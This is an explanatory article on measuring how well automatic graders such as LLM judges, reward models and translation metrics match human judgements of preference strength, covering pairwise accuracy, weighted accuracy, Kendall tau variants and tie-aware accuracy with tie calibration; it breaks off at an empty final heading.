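# Measuring how well automatic graders match human judgements of preference strength

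## Graders, human judgements and what preference strength means

An automatic grader is a system that scores or compares the outputs of language models in place of a person. Developers rely on graders because human judgement is slow and costly, while a grader can judge every answer a model produces during training or testing. A grader is useful only to the extent that its judgements match those people would have given. To check the match, researchers collect human judgements on a sample of outputs, run the grader on the same sample, and compute a statistic, called an agreement measure, that compares the two. Researchers in machine translation, who have held a shared contest of this kind for more than a decade, call the grader a "metric" and the agreement measure a "meta-metric".

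People who compare two answers can usually tell which is better, and often by how much. The simplest agreement measure uses only which answer is better, so it counts preferring dangerous medical advice to sound advice as one error, the same as preferring the slightly clumsier of two good poems. Researchers disagree about whether and how an agreement measure should distinguish between these errors. The disagreement is partly statistical, and partly due to different papers using the word "strength" for different quantities.

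### What a grader emits

The most familiar grader is the LLM judge, a large language model (LLM) whose prompt contains the task, one or more answers, and instructions for judging them. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, distinguish three protocols. In pointwise scoring, the judge receives one answer and returns a score or a category. In pairwise comparison, it receives two and returns a preference. In listwise ranking, it receives several and returns an order or a set of scores. A judge can also return a graded comparison directly. The judge in *PrivacyAlign* (2026), a study of how AI agents handle private information, outputs a number between -2 and +2 for each pair.

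A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. When it judges an answer, it therefore assigns a probability to each score it could give. Suppose a judge scores answers from 1 to 9. For answer A, it assigns probability 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "8"; for answer B, 0.6 to "7" and 0.4 to "6". An experimenter who records only the most likely score gets a tie at 7, while one who averages the scores, weighted by probability, gets 7.4 for A and 6.6 for B.

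Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, compared these two readings across four judge models and found the average more accurate in 92 of 120 cases. They also counted ties on RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs in which one answer is labelled as better. When GPT-4o scored answers separately and the experimenters kept only the most likely token, 17% of pairs tied, compared with 35% for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. On those tied pairs, the average picked the better answer about 70% of the time. Many of the ties therefore come from how the experimenter reads the judge, because the judge's probabilities still contain a slight preference.

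A reward model is a network that developers train on human preferences so that its output can guide another model's training. In the design that *RRC* (2026) calls discriminative, a language model processes the prompt and the answer, and a final linear layer turns the model's internal state into one number. A generative reward model instead predicts a label, A or B, with some probability. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) adds implicit reward models, which derive an answer's score from the ratio of its likelihoods under a model before and after training.

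The meaning of a reward model's score depends on how the model was trained. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained the two common types on matched data. A regression model learns to reproduce the rating a person gave, so its output is on the rating scale. A Bradley-Terry model learns to score the preferred response above the rejected one, and its scale has no fixed zero point. Differences between its scores predict preferences, but the absolute value of a score has no probabilistic meaning (*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, 2026).

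Learned quality scores come mostly from machine translation, where a network predicts how good a translation is, usually as a decimal number. Two decimals are rarely equal, so these scores almost never produce ties. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) compared pairs of German translations of the same English segment. Two learned scores, Metric-X and COMET-22, gave ties on 0.7% and 1.3% of the pairs. GEMBA-GPT-4, which prompts an LLM for a score and gets back one of a few round values, gave ties on 69.6%. An agreement measure therefore has to work both for graders that almost never give ties and for graders that give them on most pairs.

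### What people report

The simplest human judgement is to choose the better of two responses. Many data sets also allow ties. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examines three data sets from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote. Ties make up roughly 30 to 40% of the votes in these data sets.

Tang and colleagues argue that a draw mostly reflects the question, not how evenly matched the two models are. Draws were 37% more likely on questions rated as very easy and 35% more likely on questions rated as highly objective, while closeness between the two models' overall ratings made almost no difference. An LLM supplied the difficulty and objectivity ratings, so its errors carry over into those two figures. The finding about closeness does not depend on the LLM's ratings, and it is stronger evidence against treating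 a draw as a sign that two models are equally good.

In a graded comparison, annotators say which response they prefer and how strongly. In HelpSteer2-Preference, they chose among "slightly better", "better" and "much better" on either side, which the data set codes from -3 to +3. The designers left out a tie option so that annotators would have to pick a side. Three to five annotators judged each pair, and after averaging and rounding, 22% of pairs had an overall preference of zero. These zeros arose because annotators favoured opposite responses, not because any of them reported that the two were equal. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which asked people to compare answers to their own past questions, used a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and 148 of its 821 retained judgements fell there.

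The steps on such a scale may differ in size from one annotator to another, even when the wording is identical. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied the same scale to more than 40,000 samples and hired annotators through two companies. Preferences from one company's annotators clustered around "better" on each side, while the other company's clustered around zero. The two groups could have used the scale differently, or the second company's prompts may have been easier, which would make the real differences between responses smaller. The data can't separate these explanations, so we can't assume that a "+2" represents the same strength of preference in both groups.

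Researchers can also have people rate each response separately, then subtract one rating from the other. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this with ratings from 1 to 5, treating a difference of one point as a slight preference and two or more as a significant one. HelpSteer2's annotators both rated and compared responses, so its data can test whether subtraction gives the same answer as a direct comparison. The correlation between the graded preference and the difference in helpfulness ratings was 0.90, which is high, but the same people gave both judgements in the same task, and the preferences were averaged after outliers were removed. The remaining gap is concentrated in pairs where both responses received the same helpfulness rating. Annotators still consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of these cases, because a five-point rating is too coarse to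 record small preferences that show up in a side-by-side comparison.

Finally, researchers can pool many votes into a share. If seven of ten people prefer A, the human judgement becomes 0.7. Wang, Zhang and Choi used such shares as targets, averaging the human votes on each pair of responses in MT-Bench, a set of multi-turn conversations. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compares two whole systems by the share of contests that one wins against the other, counting a tie as half a win. Its "gap" is the distance of that share from 0.5.

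### Three quantities under one name

Each of these formats yields something that papers call preference strength, but there are three different quantities behind the name.

One meaning of preference strength is intensity, or how much a single person cares about getting one response instead of the other. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, tried to measure it in money. They collected more than 25,000 judgements from five annotators, who stated how much they would pay to have the better response instead of the worse one. They used money because five dollars is worth five times one dollar, whereas nobody can claim that "much better" is three times "slightly better". The payments were hypothetical, so the amounts are stated opinions too. In one example given a high value, the rejected response to a question about data structures was just a spreadsheet error message.

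Another meaning of preference strength is consensus, or how many people prefer the response. Consensus and intensity can easily differ. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two pairs. In one, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling mistake. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. Nearly everyone would choose the better response in both pairs, but the choice matters far more in the second. Intensity can also be high when consensus is low. Zhang and colleagues found that in 11% of pairs in MultiPref, a data set with four annotators per pair, and in 15% of pairs in HelpSteer2, some annotators significantly preferred one response while others significantly preferred the other. The average preference in such pairs may be near zero.

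The last quantity is the gap between hidden scores. It comes from a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 and that now underlies most reward models and most leaderboards. The Bradley-Terry model gives every response (or every system) a hidden score s. The chance that A beats B depends only on the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(-(s_A - s_B)))

When the scores are equal, the chance is 0.50. A gap of 0.2 raises it to 0.55, and a gap of 2.2 raises it to 0.90. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the chance. The formula can also be used in reverse to calculate the gap from a share. The gap is the natural logarithm of the odds, so a share of 0.90, which means odds of 0.90 to 0.10, gives a gap of 2.2. This is why the hidden gap looks like a measure of strength. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) similarly define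 strength as the difference between two utilities, and note that ordinary Bradley-Terry training captures some of it without any graded labels.

Inferring a quality gap from choices requires assumptions, however. One way to derive the formula is to assume that a person compares two noisy impressions of quality. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) shows that if the noise differs between prompts, choices reveal only the gap divided by the noise. A true gap of 2.2 with noise of 1 and a true gap of 4.4 with noise of 2 both produce a choice probability of 0.90, so no number of binary votes can distinguish them. The paper also notes that the model does not represent ties or degrees of preference, so relating a "+2" to a hidden gap requires a further assumption.

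Most training sets contain only one vote per pair, so there is no share of votes to convert into a gap. On its own, a single vote for A is best explained by an infinite gap. Kaufmann and colleagues explain that training still gives sensible finite numbers because a neural network has to score similar responses similarly, so the gap for one pair also depends on votes on other pairs. But these gaps don't necessarily follow human judgement closely. Zhang and colleagues ran a strong Bradley-Terry reward model, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, on MultiPref. The model's average probability for its chosen response was 0.84 where annotators agreed on a winner, and still 0.76 where most of them had called the pair a tie. Their own reward models also gave similar gaps to pairs on which people were split and pairs on which people agreed.

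Whitfill and Slocum go further and argue that Bradley-Terry gaps are a poor guide to intensity in general. Part of their evidence is that a model trained on dollar amounts predicted held-out dollar amounts with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. This shows that the amounts carry real information, but it is weaker evidence against Bradley-Terry because the winning model was trained on the same quantity it was tested on. They also note that the dollar amounts do not follow the logistic curve that Bradley-Terry, on their reading, requires. That inference is doubtful, because Bradley-Terry assumes logistic noise when the same choice is repeated but does not restrict how gaps vary between pairs. Their spelling-mistake example is a better argument and does not depend on statistics.

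Even if consensus can't stand in for intensity, it should stand in for the hidden gap under Bradley-Terry, because votes are more divided on close pairs. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, consider using annotator disagreement this way, but report that they know of no systematic study of how well it works. A finding that a grader "tracks preference strength" is therefore definite only if the paper specifies whether it measured consensus, the hidden gap or intensity.

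### From scores to pairs

Data for testing a grader come in two layouts. In one, people and the grader score each response separately, and the researcher forms the pairs afterwards. Ten responses to a prompt yield 45 pairs, but these pairs are not independent. For example, if A scores two points above B and B scores one point above C, then A must score three points above C. In the other layout, people grade each pair directly, and the researcher compares that grade with the grader's score for the first response minus its score for the second. Human grades given this way need not add up as they do in the first layout. The sign convention needs care because a positive number here means that the first response is better, while in the HelpSteer data sets it means that the second is better.

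Deutsch and colleagues define five classes of pairs. A pair is concordant if people and the grader put it in the same order and discordant if they put it in opposite orders. If either side scores the two items equally, the pair is tied for people only, tied for the grader only, or tied for both. Suppose people score four translations 5, 5, 3 and 1, and a grader scores them 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. Of the six pairs, two are concordant (the first translation against the third and the fourth), two are discordant (the fourth against the second and the third), one is tied for people only (the first against the second) and one is tied for the grader only (the second against the third). Several of the rival agreement measures differ only in how they handle pairs that are tied for one side but not the other.

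The researcher must also decide which pairs to analyse together. Pooling all responses to all prompts can make a grader look better than it is. Suppose people rate answers to easy questions highly and answers to hard questions poorly, and a grader does the same only because it can detect hard questions. Its pooled scores will agree well with people's, even if it cannot tell which of two answers to the same question is better. Computing agreement within each prompt and then averaging removes this effect, and Chen and colleagues do this by default. Graded comparisons partly avoid the problem because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but the sizes of the grades still vary from prompt to prompt.

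To compare systems, the researcher averages each system's scores over many prompts, or fits a Bradley-Terry score to each system, and checks whether the grader and people rank the systems alike. Errors on single answers can cancel out in the average, so a grader may rank systems well but do badly at comparing answers to the same prompt. *DSArena* (2026), which tests language models on data analysis, reports both how often each of three LLM judges agrees with the human vote and how closely each judge's leaderboard matches the human one, using the same 500 comparisons.

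### Three imaginary graders

A small example illustrates the choice between agreement measures. Six pairs of responses have human grades from -3 to +3, where a positive grade means a preference for the first response. Three graders, P, Q and R, produce the following score differences.

| Pair | Human grade | Grader P | Grader Q | Grader R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +3 | -1 | +1 |
| 2 | -3 | -3 | +1 | -1 |
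| 3 | +2 | +2 | +2 | +1 |
| 4 | -2 | -2 | -2 | -1 |
| 5 | +1 | -1 | +3 | +1 |
| 6 | -1 | +1 | -3 | -1 |

P and Q each pick the wrong response in two of the six pairs. P makes its errors on pairs that people found nearly equal, while Q makes them on pairs where people saw a large difference. P also gets the size of every difference right, even in the two pairs where it gets the direction wrong, whereas Q gives its largest differences to the pairs where human preferences were slightest. R always picks the response that people prefer, but its output is the same size every time, so it doesn't distinguish strong preferences from slight ones.

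Q looks worse than P, though a plain count of errors does not show this. Choosing between P and R is harder, because it depends on how the grader will be used. R makes no mistakes, which is enough for a developer who only needs to pick the better of two answers. A developer who has to weigh a large improvement on one prompt against small losses on several others gets no help from R and might prefer P despite its two mistakes. How serious those mistakes are depends on how far a grade of +1 can be trusted. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* repeated their judgements after three days, they chose the same side for 73.9% of their "much better" verdicts but only 58.6% of their "slightly better" ones.

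## Counting how often the grader picks the preferred response

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the grader gives the higher score to the response that people prefer, so that its score difference has the same sign as the human judgement. Of the three imaginary graders, P and Q match the human sign on four of the six pairs, for an accuracy of 0.67, while R matches it on all six, for an accuracy of 1.00.

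Reward models are usually evaluated by how often they pick the preferred response, according to *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), a theoretical study of how reward models guide training. Chen and colleagues also made this the main measure in their benchmark of LLM judges. Scores and rankings both imply a preference for each pair, so they could use the same measure for pointwise, pairwise and listwise judging. For direct comparisons, they showed each pair in both orders and averaged the results, so that a judge could not score better by always favouring the first document.

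### The case for a plain count

The best argument for pairwise accuracy is that it tests a grader on the task developers most often give it, which is choosing between outputs. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) discusses one example, best-of-N selection, where a model writes several answers to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The top answer is chosen whether it leads by 0.1 or 5. In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) used the same procedure to train Meta's chat models, sampling several answers and training on the one their reward model scored highest. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* also provides some evidence that accuracy predicts training results, having found it a better predictor than rank correlation.

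Accuracy is also easy to interpret. A score of 75% means that the grader and people agree on three pairs out of four, and a coin toss would score 50%. But a simple rule can sometimes do better. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, each pair contains one answer written with access to the user's stored memories and one written without. If people prefer one kind more often, a rule that always picks that kind will score above 50%, and the existing graders in that study did little better than such a rule. The score also depends on how ties are handled. Girrbach and colleagues point out that a grader that gets 40% of pairs right and 10% wrong, and ties the rest, will score 65% if the researcher breaks ties at random.

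Finally, measuring accuracy doesn't require assuming a scale. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) notes that the share of misordered pairs stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the scores. If a grader gives three answers 2, 3 and 10, squaring the scores gives 4, 9 and 100, which changes every gap but keeps the order. A researcher can therefore compare a judge that scores from 1 to 10 with a reward model whose scores have no natural zero. This also helps with human judgements, because two groups of annotators may mean different things by "much better" and still agree on which response is better.

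When there are no ties, accuracy contains the same information as Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that runs from -1 (every pair reversed) to +1 (every pair in the same order). Let C be the number of concordant pairs and D the number of discordant pairs:

accuracy = C / (C + D)

tau = (C - D) / (C + D)

Tau is the concordant share minus the discordant share, so tau = 2 × accuracy - 1, or accuracy = (tau + 1) / 2. Grader P has four concordant pairs and two discordant ones, so its tau is 0.33 and its accuracy is 0.67. A tau of 0.5 means that the grader orders 75% of pairs correctly. The same arithmetic applies when each pair consists of two whole systems, as in *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024), a study of machine translation.

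### Are judges comparators or rulers?

Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that LLM judges are better at comparing answers than at measuring their quality. A judge may have no consistent standard for giving 0.81 rather than 0.86, yet still pick the better answer. He tested this on a public sample of responses to Chatbot Arena prompts. Across 480 responses, the correlation between the judge's scores and reference scores was only 0.390. He then formed every pair of responses whose reference scores differed, about 111,000 pairs. When the judge also gave the two responses different scores, it favoured the same response as the reference 73.6% of the time.

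The conclusion is plausible, but these figures are weak evidence for it. The judge was GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the reference scores came from GPT-5, so the study measures how well one LLM agrees with another. The 73.6% also leaves out ties, which were very common because the judge gave exactly 0.85 to 61% of the responses. When Sood counts each tie as half right, agreement falls to 64.1%. The two figures imply that the judge tied about 40% of the pairs. The formula relating accuracy to tau also fails when there are ties. It would convert Sood's reported tau of 0.360 to an accuracy of 68%, which matches neither of the accuracy figures he reports.

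The contrast between 0.390 and 73.6% is also partly misleading, because a correlation of zero corresponds to an accuracy of 50%. If two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, they put a random pair in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. For r = 0.390, that is 63%, almost the same as the 64.1% that Sood finds with ties included. The scores in his sample are far from normal, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that the judge's comparisons agree with the reference about as much as its scores do.

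Most of Sood's pairs also match answers to different prompts, a choice developers don't face. He did check 49 pairs of answers to the same prompt. The judge tied 23 and was right on 22 of the other 26, or 84.6%. But 18 of those 26 involved a model labelled "unhelpful", and the judge got all 18 right. It got only four of the remaining eight right.

Asking a judge for a direct comparison doesn't solve the problem either. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini scored pairs of responses on a ten-point scale, and the average gaps were only 0.19 and 0.36 points. The same judges still named winners when required to choose, but their choices often flipped on questions where the scores were nearly equal. LLM judges seem to compare responses well mainly when the difference is large. In Sood's data too, accuracy on untied pairs rises to 82.0% when the reference scores differ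 by more than 0.3.

Sood accepts that the sign of a score difference can't distinguish a narrow win from a large one, but argues that this information is worth keeping only if the grader's magnitudes are trustworthy. That is a good reason to ignore the size of the grader's score differences, but not the strength of the human preferences. A researcher who distrusts all of the grader's magnitudes can still care whether its mistakes fall on pairs where the human preference is strong.

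### All mistakes count the same

The main objection to pairwise accuracy is that a miss on a slight preference counts as much as a miss on a strong one. P and Q have the same accuracy, but only Q picks the much worse response in the two pairs that people graded +3 and -3.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N* includes a proof that the share of misordered pairs does not, in general, bound how much true quality is lost by selecting with an imperfect grader. This weakens the argument that accuracy is a suitable measure for graders used to select answers. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which one is excellent and the rest are mediocre. A grader that ranks the mediocre answers perfectly but puts the excellent one last would never select the excellent answer over another, yet it gets 99.8% of pairs right, because only 999 of the 499,500 pairs include that answer.

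A grader's accuracy also depends on which pairs the researcher tests. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* defines accuracy relative to a particular distribution of pairs, and warns that benchmark results may mislead if the benchmark's outputs differ from those the reward model will score in training. The same grader will score lower on a test set with more close pairs.

### Accuracy at each strength level

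One fix is to report accuracy separately for each level of human preference strength, as Touvron and colleagues did in 2023. Their annotators chose the better of two responses and labelled the choice "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "negligibly better / unsure". The team trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for safety, and tested both on held-out helpfulness and safety pairs. The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right.

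| Reward model and test pairs | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better / unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety model, safety pairs | 94.3 | 76.3 | 65.7 | 55.3 | 64.5 |
| Helpfulness model, safety pairs | 89.9 | 73.2 | 63.8 | 54.5 | 62.8 |
| Safety model, helpfulness pairs | 64.6 | 57.5 | 53.8 | 52.2 | 56.2 |
| Helpfulness model, helpfulness pairs | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.9 | 54.7 | 63.2 |

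Models with similar overall accuracy can differ widely on the strongest preferences. On safety pairs, the two models are less than two points apart overall, but the helpfulness model makes nearly twice as many mistakes on the "significantly better" pairs (10.1% against 5.7%). When each model is tested on its own kind of pair, the safety model scores 64.5% overall and the helpfulness model 63.2%, but the safety model is almost 14 points better on the strongest preferences. The safety test set must contain many close pairs, because the safety model would have scored 72.9% if the set had equal numbers of pairs at each level. Touvron and colleagues considered accuracy on the more distinct responses the most important for improving their chat models.

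Low accuracy on slight preferences is harder to interpret, because the grader may be missing real but small differences or the human labels may be close to arbitrary. Touvron and colleagues report that their annotators also agreed with each other more on distinct pairs, but the size of this effect varies. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* tested how often a held-out annotator in HelpSteer3 preferred the same response as the other annotators when the others were unanimous. Agreement was only 3.65 percentage points higher when the others' preferences were strong than when they were weak. Reports should therefore give human agreement alongside the grader's accuracy at each level of preference strength.

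Recent studies report parts of such a breakdown. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (October 2026) tested graders only on the 291 pairs with a "much better" verdict, leaving out slight preferences because people repeated them so inconsistently. The study's own model was right on 72.8% of these pairs, an LLM judge on 59.6%, and existing reward models on an average of 58.8%. The LLM judge and existing reward models were therefore often wrong even when users had a clear favourite. *VA-Judger* (2026), a study of graders for video with sound, found that Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed with people on 60% of 200 pairs of clips of similar overall quality.

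Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, took passages that people had graded for relevance to a search query and asked four small open models to choose between passages with different grades. The models' choices depended on the order of the passages more often when the grades were close, but this still happened in nearly a third of cases when one passage had the top grade and the other was irrelevant. An overall accuracy figure would not show that the models were also failing on the easiest pairs.

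Brocai and Becker argue for a similar breakdown when the aim is to rank texts or systems. They group pairs by how far apart the two items are in the ranking. Close pairs account for most of the disagreement that lowers a judge's overall figures, but mistakes on them barely affect the ranking.

Some researchers instead sort pairs by the size of the grader's own score difference. In *ReFigBench* (2026), where AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable slides, the judge agreed with 72.4% of the 2,990 human annotations that expressed a clear preference, and agreement rose with the judge's margin. This helps a developer decide when to trust the judge, but it can't show whether the mistakes fall on pairs that matter to people. For example, it can't distinguish P from Q, because each is wrong whenever its two scores differ by 1 and right whenever they differ by 2 or 3.

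In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also measure the severity of mistakes by the grader's margin. They trained one reward model on binary judgements and another on graded preferences, then tested both on RewardBench. The first made 433 mistakes with an average margin of 3.83, and the second made 282 with an average margin of 0.50. The drop in mistakes is clear evidence of improvement, but the drop in margin is less clear evidence because their method also keeps the second model's scores small. Dividing all of a grader's scores by ten would also shrink its margins without correcting any mistakes.

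### Weighting each pair by its strength

A breakdown by level gives several numbers, each based on fewer pairs. With 100 pairs at a level, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of error of more than eight points. A researcher who wants a single number can instead weight each pair by the size of its human grade:

strength-weighted accuracy = total strength of the pairs the grader gets right / total strength of all pairs

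The strengths in the example are 3, 3, 2, 2, 1 and 1, which add up to 12. P is right on the first four pairs, so it scores 10/12, or 0.83. Q is right on the last four and scores 6/12, or 0.50. R scores 12/12, or 1.00. The measure now distinguishes P from Q. A coin toss still scores 0.50 on average, so Q does no better than chance on this measure, even though it picks the preferred response in two-thirds of pairs.

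The drawback of weighting is that the researcher has to assume a scale. Weights of 3, 2 and 1 treat one mistake on a "much better" pair as equal to three mistakes on "slightly better" pairs, and nothing in the labels justifies that ratio. If the weights are the squares of the grades, P scores 0.93 and Q scores 0.36. P stays ahead under any weights that increase with strength, but other comparisons are less stable. A grader that misses one "much better" pair scores lower than a grader that misses two "slightly better" pairs if the stronger pair counts three times as much, but higher if it counts one and a half times as much. Afsharrad and colleagues raise the same problem for reward model training, where developers also choose such weights by hand. *WorldJen* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026), a benchmark for video models, uses weighted human votes to fit Bradley-Terry scores to the models,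 so its ranking depends on a similar choice.

The weights can also favour pairs with weaker preferences. *Measuring the Measuring Tools* (2022) tests measures of how different two collections of text are, and its weighted accuracy gives more credit for harder judgements. If each pair in the example had a weight of one divided by its strength, Q would score 0.82 and P only 0.45. These weights suit a researcher trying to distinguish two good graders that both get the easy pairs right. A developer who wants to avoid serious mistakes needs the opposite weights, so a strength-weighted accuracy means little unless the researcher explains what the weights are for.

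### A perfect score with no information about strength

R scores 100% at every strength level and 1.00 under any weights, although its output always has the same size. Both repairs use the strength of the human preference, but they still use only the sign of the grader's score difference. A grader that gave a difference of 1 to the pairs people graded 3, and a difference of 3 to the pairs they graded 1, would also get a perfect score as long as every sign was right. Accuracy needs no scale because rescaling the scores can't change it, and for the same reason it can't show whether the sizes of the differences mean anything.

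Afsharrad and colleagues tested whether real reward models have this weakness. They fitted cut-off points that turned the score differences of trained Bradley-Terry models into grades from -3 to +3, then compared these with the human grades of 448 HelpSteer2 pairs. One of the models had been trained to give strong preferences more weight, which is the training equivalent of strength-weighted accuracy. It came within one level of the human grade on 37.1% of pairs. Picking one of the seven grades at random would do so on 29% to 43% of pairs, depending on how the human grades are distributed. A similar model averaged 75.7% accuracy on RewardBench. A model trained to predict the grades directly came within one level on 72.5% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, so the grades are at least partly predictable. The test also partly measures direction, because a prediction that favours the wrong response counts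 as a miss if it is more than one level from the human grade.

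## Giving credit for recognising ties

Pairwise accuracy usually leaves out pairs that people scored as equal, because neither response is the right choice. Deutsch and colleagues argue that this discards evidence. A human tie is a judgement about preference strength: the person found no preference worth recording. A grader should therefore get credit for reproducing it.

Their argument depends on how the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which runs the field's annual contest for graders, collects its human scores. In the data they use, expert translators mark each error in a translation and its severity, and these marks add up to a score. Two translations without errors therefore get the same score. In WMT's English-German data for 2022, human scores tied for 53% of the pairs of translations of the same source text, and three-quarters of those ties were between two error-free translations.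 WMT's earlier scores came from crowd workers and were less reliable, which gave the organisers a reason to leave out human ties, or even to use only pairs with a large gap in score. As translation systems improve, more pairs will tie, and leaving out ties will discard more of the data.

### What each formula does with a tie

The five classes of pair from the first section need symbols here:

- C: concordant pairs
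- D: discordant pairs
- T_h: pairs tied for people only
- T_m: pairs tied for the grader only
- T_hm: pairs tied for both

N is the total of all five. Maurice Kendall published tau-a in 1938 and tau-b in 1945. WMT's organisers later devised three variants, which Deutsch and colleagues label by year. If there are no ties, every version of tau in the table reduces to (C - D) / (C + D), the formula in the previous section.

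| Measure | Formula | Treatment of ties | Years in use at WMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | (C - D) / N | Every tie counts as zero | None |
| tau-b | (C - D) / √((C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)) | A tie on one side pulls the value towards zero; a tie on both sides drops out | 2021–22 |
| tau-10 | (C - D - T_m) / (C + D + T_m) | Human ties drop out; a tie for the grader only counts as a reversed pair | 2010–12, 2017–20 |
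| tau-13 | (C - D) / (C + D) | Every tie drops out | 2013 |
| tau-14 | (C - D) / (C + D + T_m) | Human ties drop out; a tie for the grader only counts as zero | 2014–16 |
| acc_eq | (C + T_hm) / N | A tie on both sides counts as right; a tie on one side counts as wrong | From 2023 |

The last row is tie-aware accuracy, which Deutsch and colleagues propose. It is the only measure in the table with T_hm in the numerator, so only it gives credit for a correct tie. They also define a version that runs from -1 to +1, equal to 2 × acc_eq - 1, but prefer the accuracy because it is simply the share of pairs the grader gets right.

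They illustrate the difference with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One grader scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1. It reproduces all six human ties and orders eight of the other nine pairs correctly, reversing only the last two. Another grader scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. It orders all nine untied pairs correctly but gives four different scores to the four translations that people scored the same. The table adds a grader that copies the human scores.

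| Measure | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Exact copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| tau-a | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| tau-b | 0.78 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| tau-10, tau-13 and tau-14 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| acc_eq | 0.93 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Tie-aware accuracy is 14/15 for the grader with one reversed pair and 9/15 for the grader that never ties. Their tau-b values are nearly equal, and the other versions of tau are higher for the grader that never ties. Tau-a and WMT's three variants give that grader the same value as an exact copy of the human scores.

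This is a convincing case against those formulas as measures of agreement, but it doesn't show that the grader with 14/15 is more useful. Suppose a developer wants to keep only the best translation. If higher scores are better, the grader with 14/15 selects the translation people scored 1, while the grader that never ties selects the one they scored 2. If the scores are error counts, both select an error-free translation. So the grader that never ties is at least as good for selection either way. The grader with 14/15 is better for deciding whether a difference is worth acting on, for example whether a new system's translation improves on the old one at all.

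### A loophole in averaged correlations

Tau-b has another weakness when researchers compute it separately for each source text and then average the results. If a grader gives every translation of a text the same score, C, D and T_h are all zero, so tau-b is zero divided by zero. In practice, researchers drop that text from the average. Suppose a grader's tau-b is 0.6, 0.5 and -0.2 on three texts, for an average of 0.3. If it gave equal scores to all translations of the third text, its average would rise to 0.55.

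Deutsch and colleagues showed that this works on real data. They sorted the decimal scores of Metric-X, a learned grader, into a few equal-width bands. Translations of similar quality fell into the same band, many of the difficult texts dropped out of the average, and the average tau-b rose sharply. The loophole also affected the 2022 results, though they don't claim that anyone cheated in this way. MaTESe, a grader that marks errors and adds them up, had a higher tau-b than Metric-X (0.281 against 0.270), but its average covered 773 texts and Metric-X's covered 1,133. On the same 773 texts, Metric-X's tau-b was 0.296.

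Counting an undefined correlation as zero would close the loophole, but it would also penalise a grader for tying translations that people tied too. Tie-aware accuracy is always defined, so no text has to be excluded.

### Calibrating a grader's ties

Without adjustment, tie-aware accuracy is unfair to graders that output decimals, because they almost never produce ties. On the 2022 English-German data, for example, Metric-X scored 0.325, while a grader that calls every pair a tie scored 0.534.

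Deutsch and colleagues therefore treat two scores as tied if they are close enough, and search for the definition of "close enough" that suits each grader best. They call this tie calibration:

1. Compute the absolute difference between the grader's two scores for every pair of translations of the same text.
2. Sort the pairs from the smallest difference to the largest.
3. Start with a threshold of zero and raise it to each difference in turn. A pair whose difference is no larger than the threshold becomes a tie for the grader, so it moves into T_hm if people tied it and into T_m if they didn't. Recompute acc_eq after each step.
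4. Keep the threshold that gave the highest acc_eq.

Each grader gets one threshold for the whole test set. In the example above, the grader with scores from 0 to 5 starts with nine correct pairs. A threshold of 1 turns five pairs into ties. Three of them are human ties, which the grader now gets right, and the other two are pairs it previously ordered correctly and now gets wrong. The total rises to ten, or 0.67. A threshold of 2 also gives ten, and higher thresholds give fewer, so calibration helps this grader only a little. The grader with one reversed pair keeps a threshold of zero, because any higher threshold would lower its score.

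Sorting the pairs takes the most time. With n translations there are up to n(n - 1)/2 pairs, and the running time grows in proportion to n² log n. Comparing only translations of the same text keeps this manageable. The 2022 English-German data contain about 120,000 such pairs, whereas comparing every translation with every other would give 169 million. For very large sets, Deutsch and colleagues search a random sample of the pairs. In 30 trials with a tenth of the pairs, the resulting accuracy was never off by more than 0.00005.

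### The 2022 English-German results

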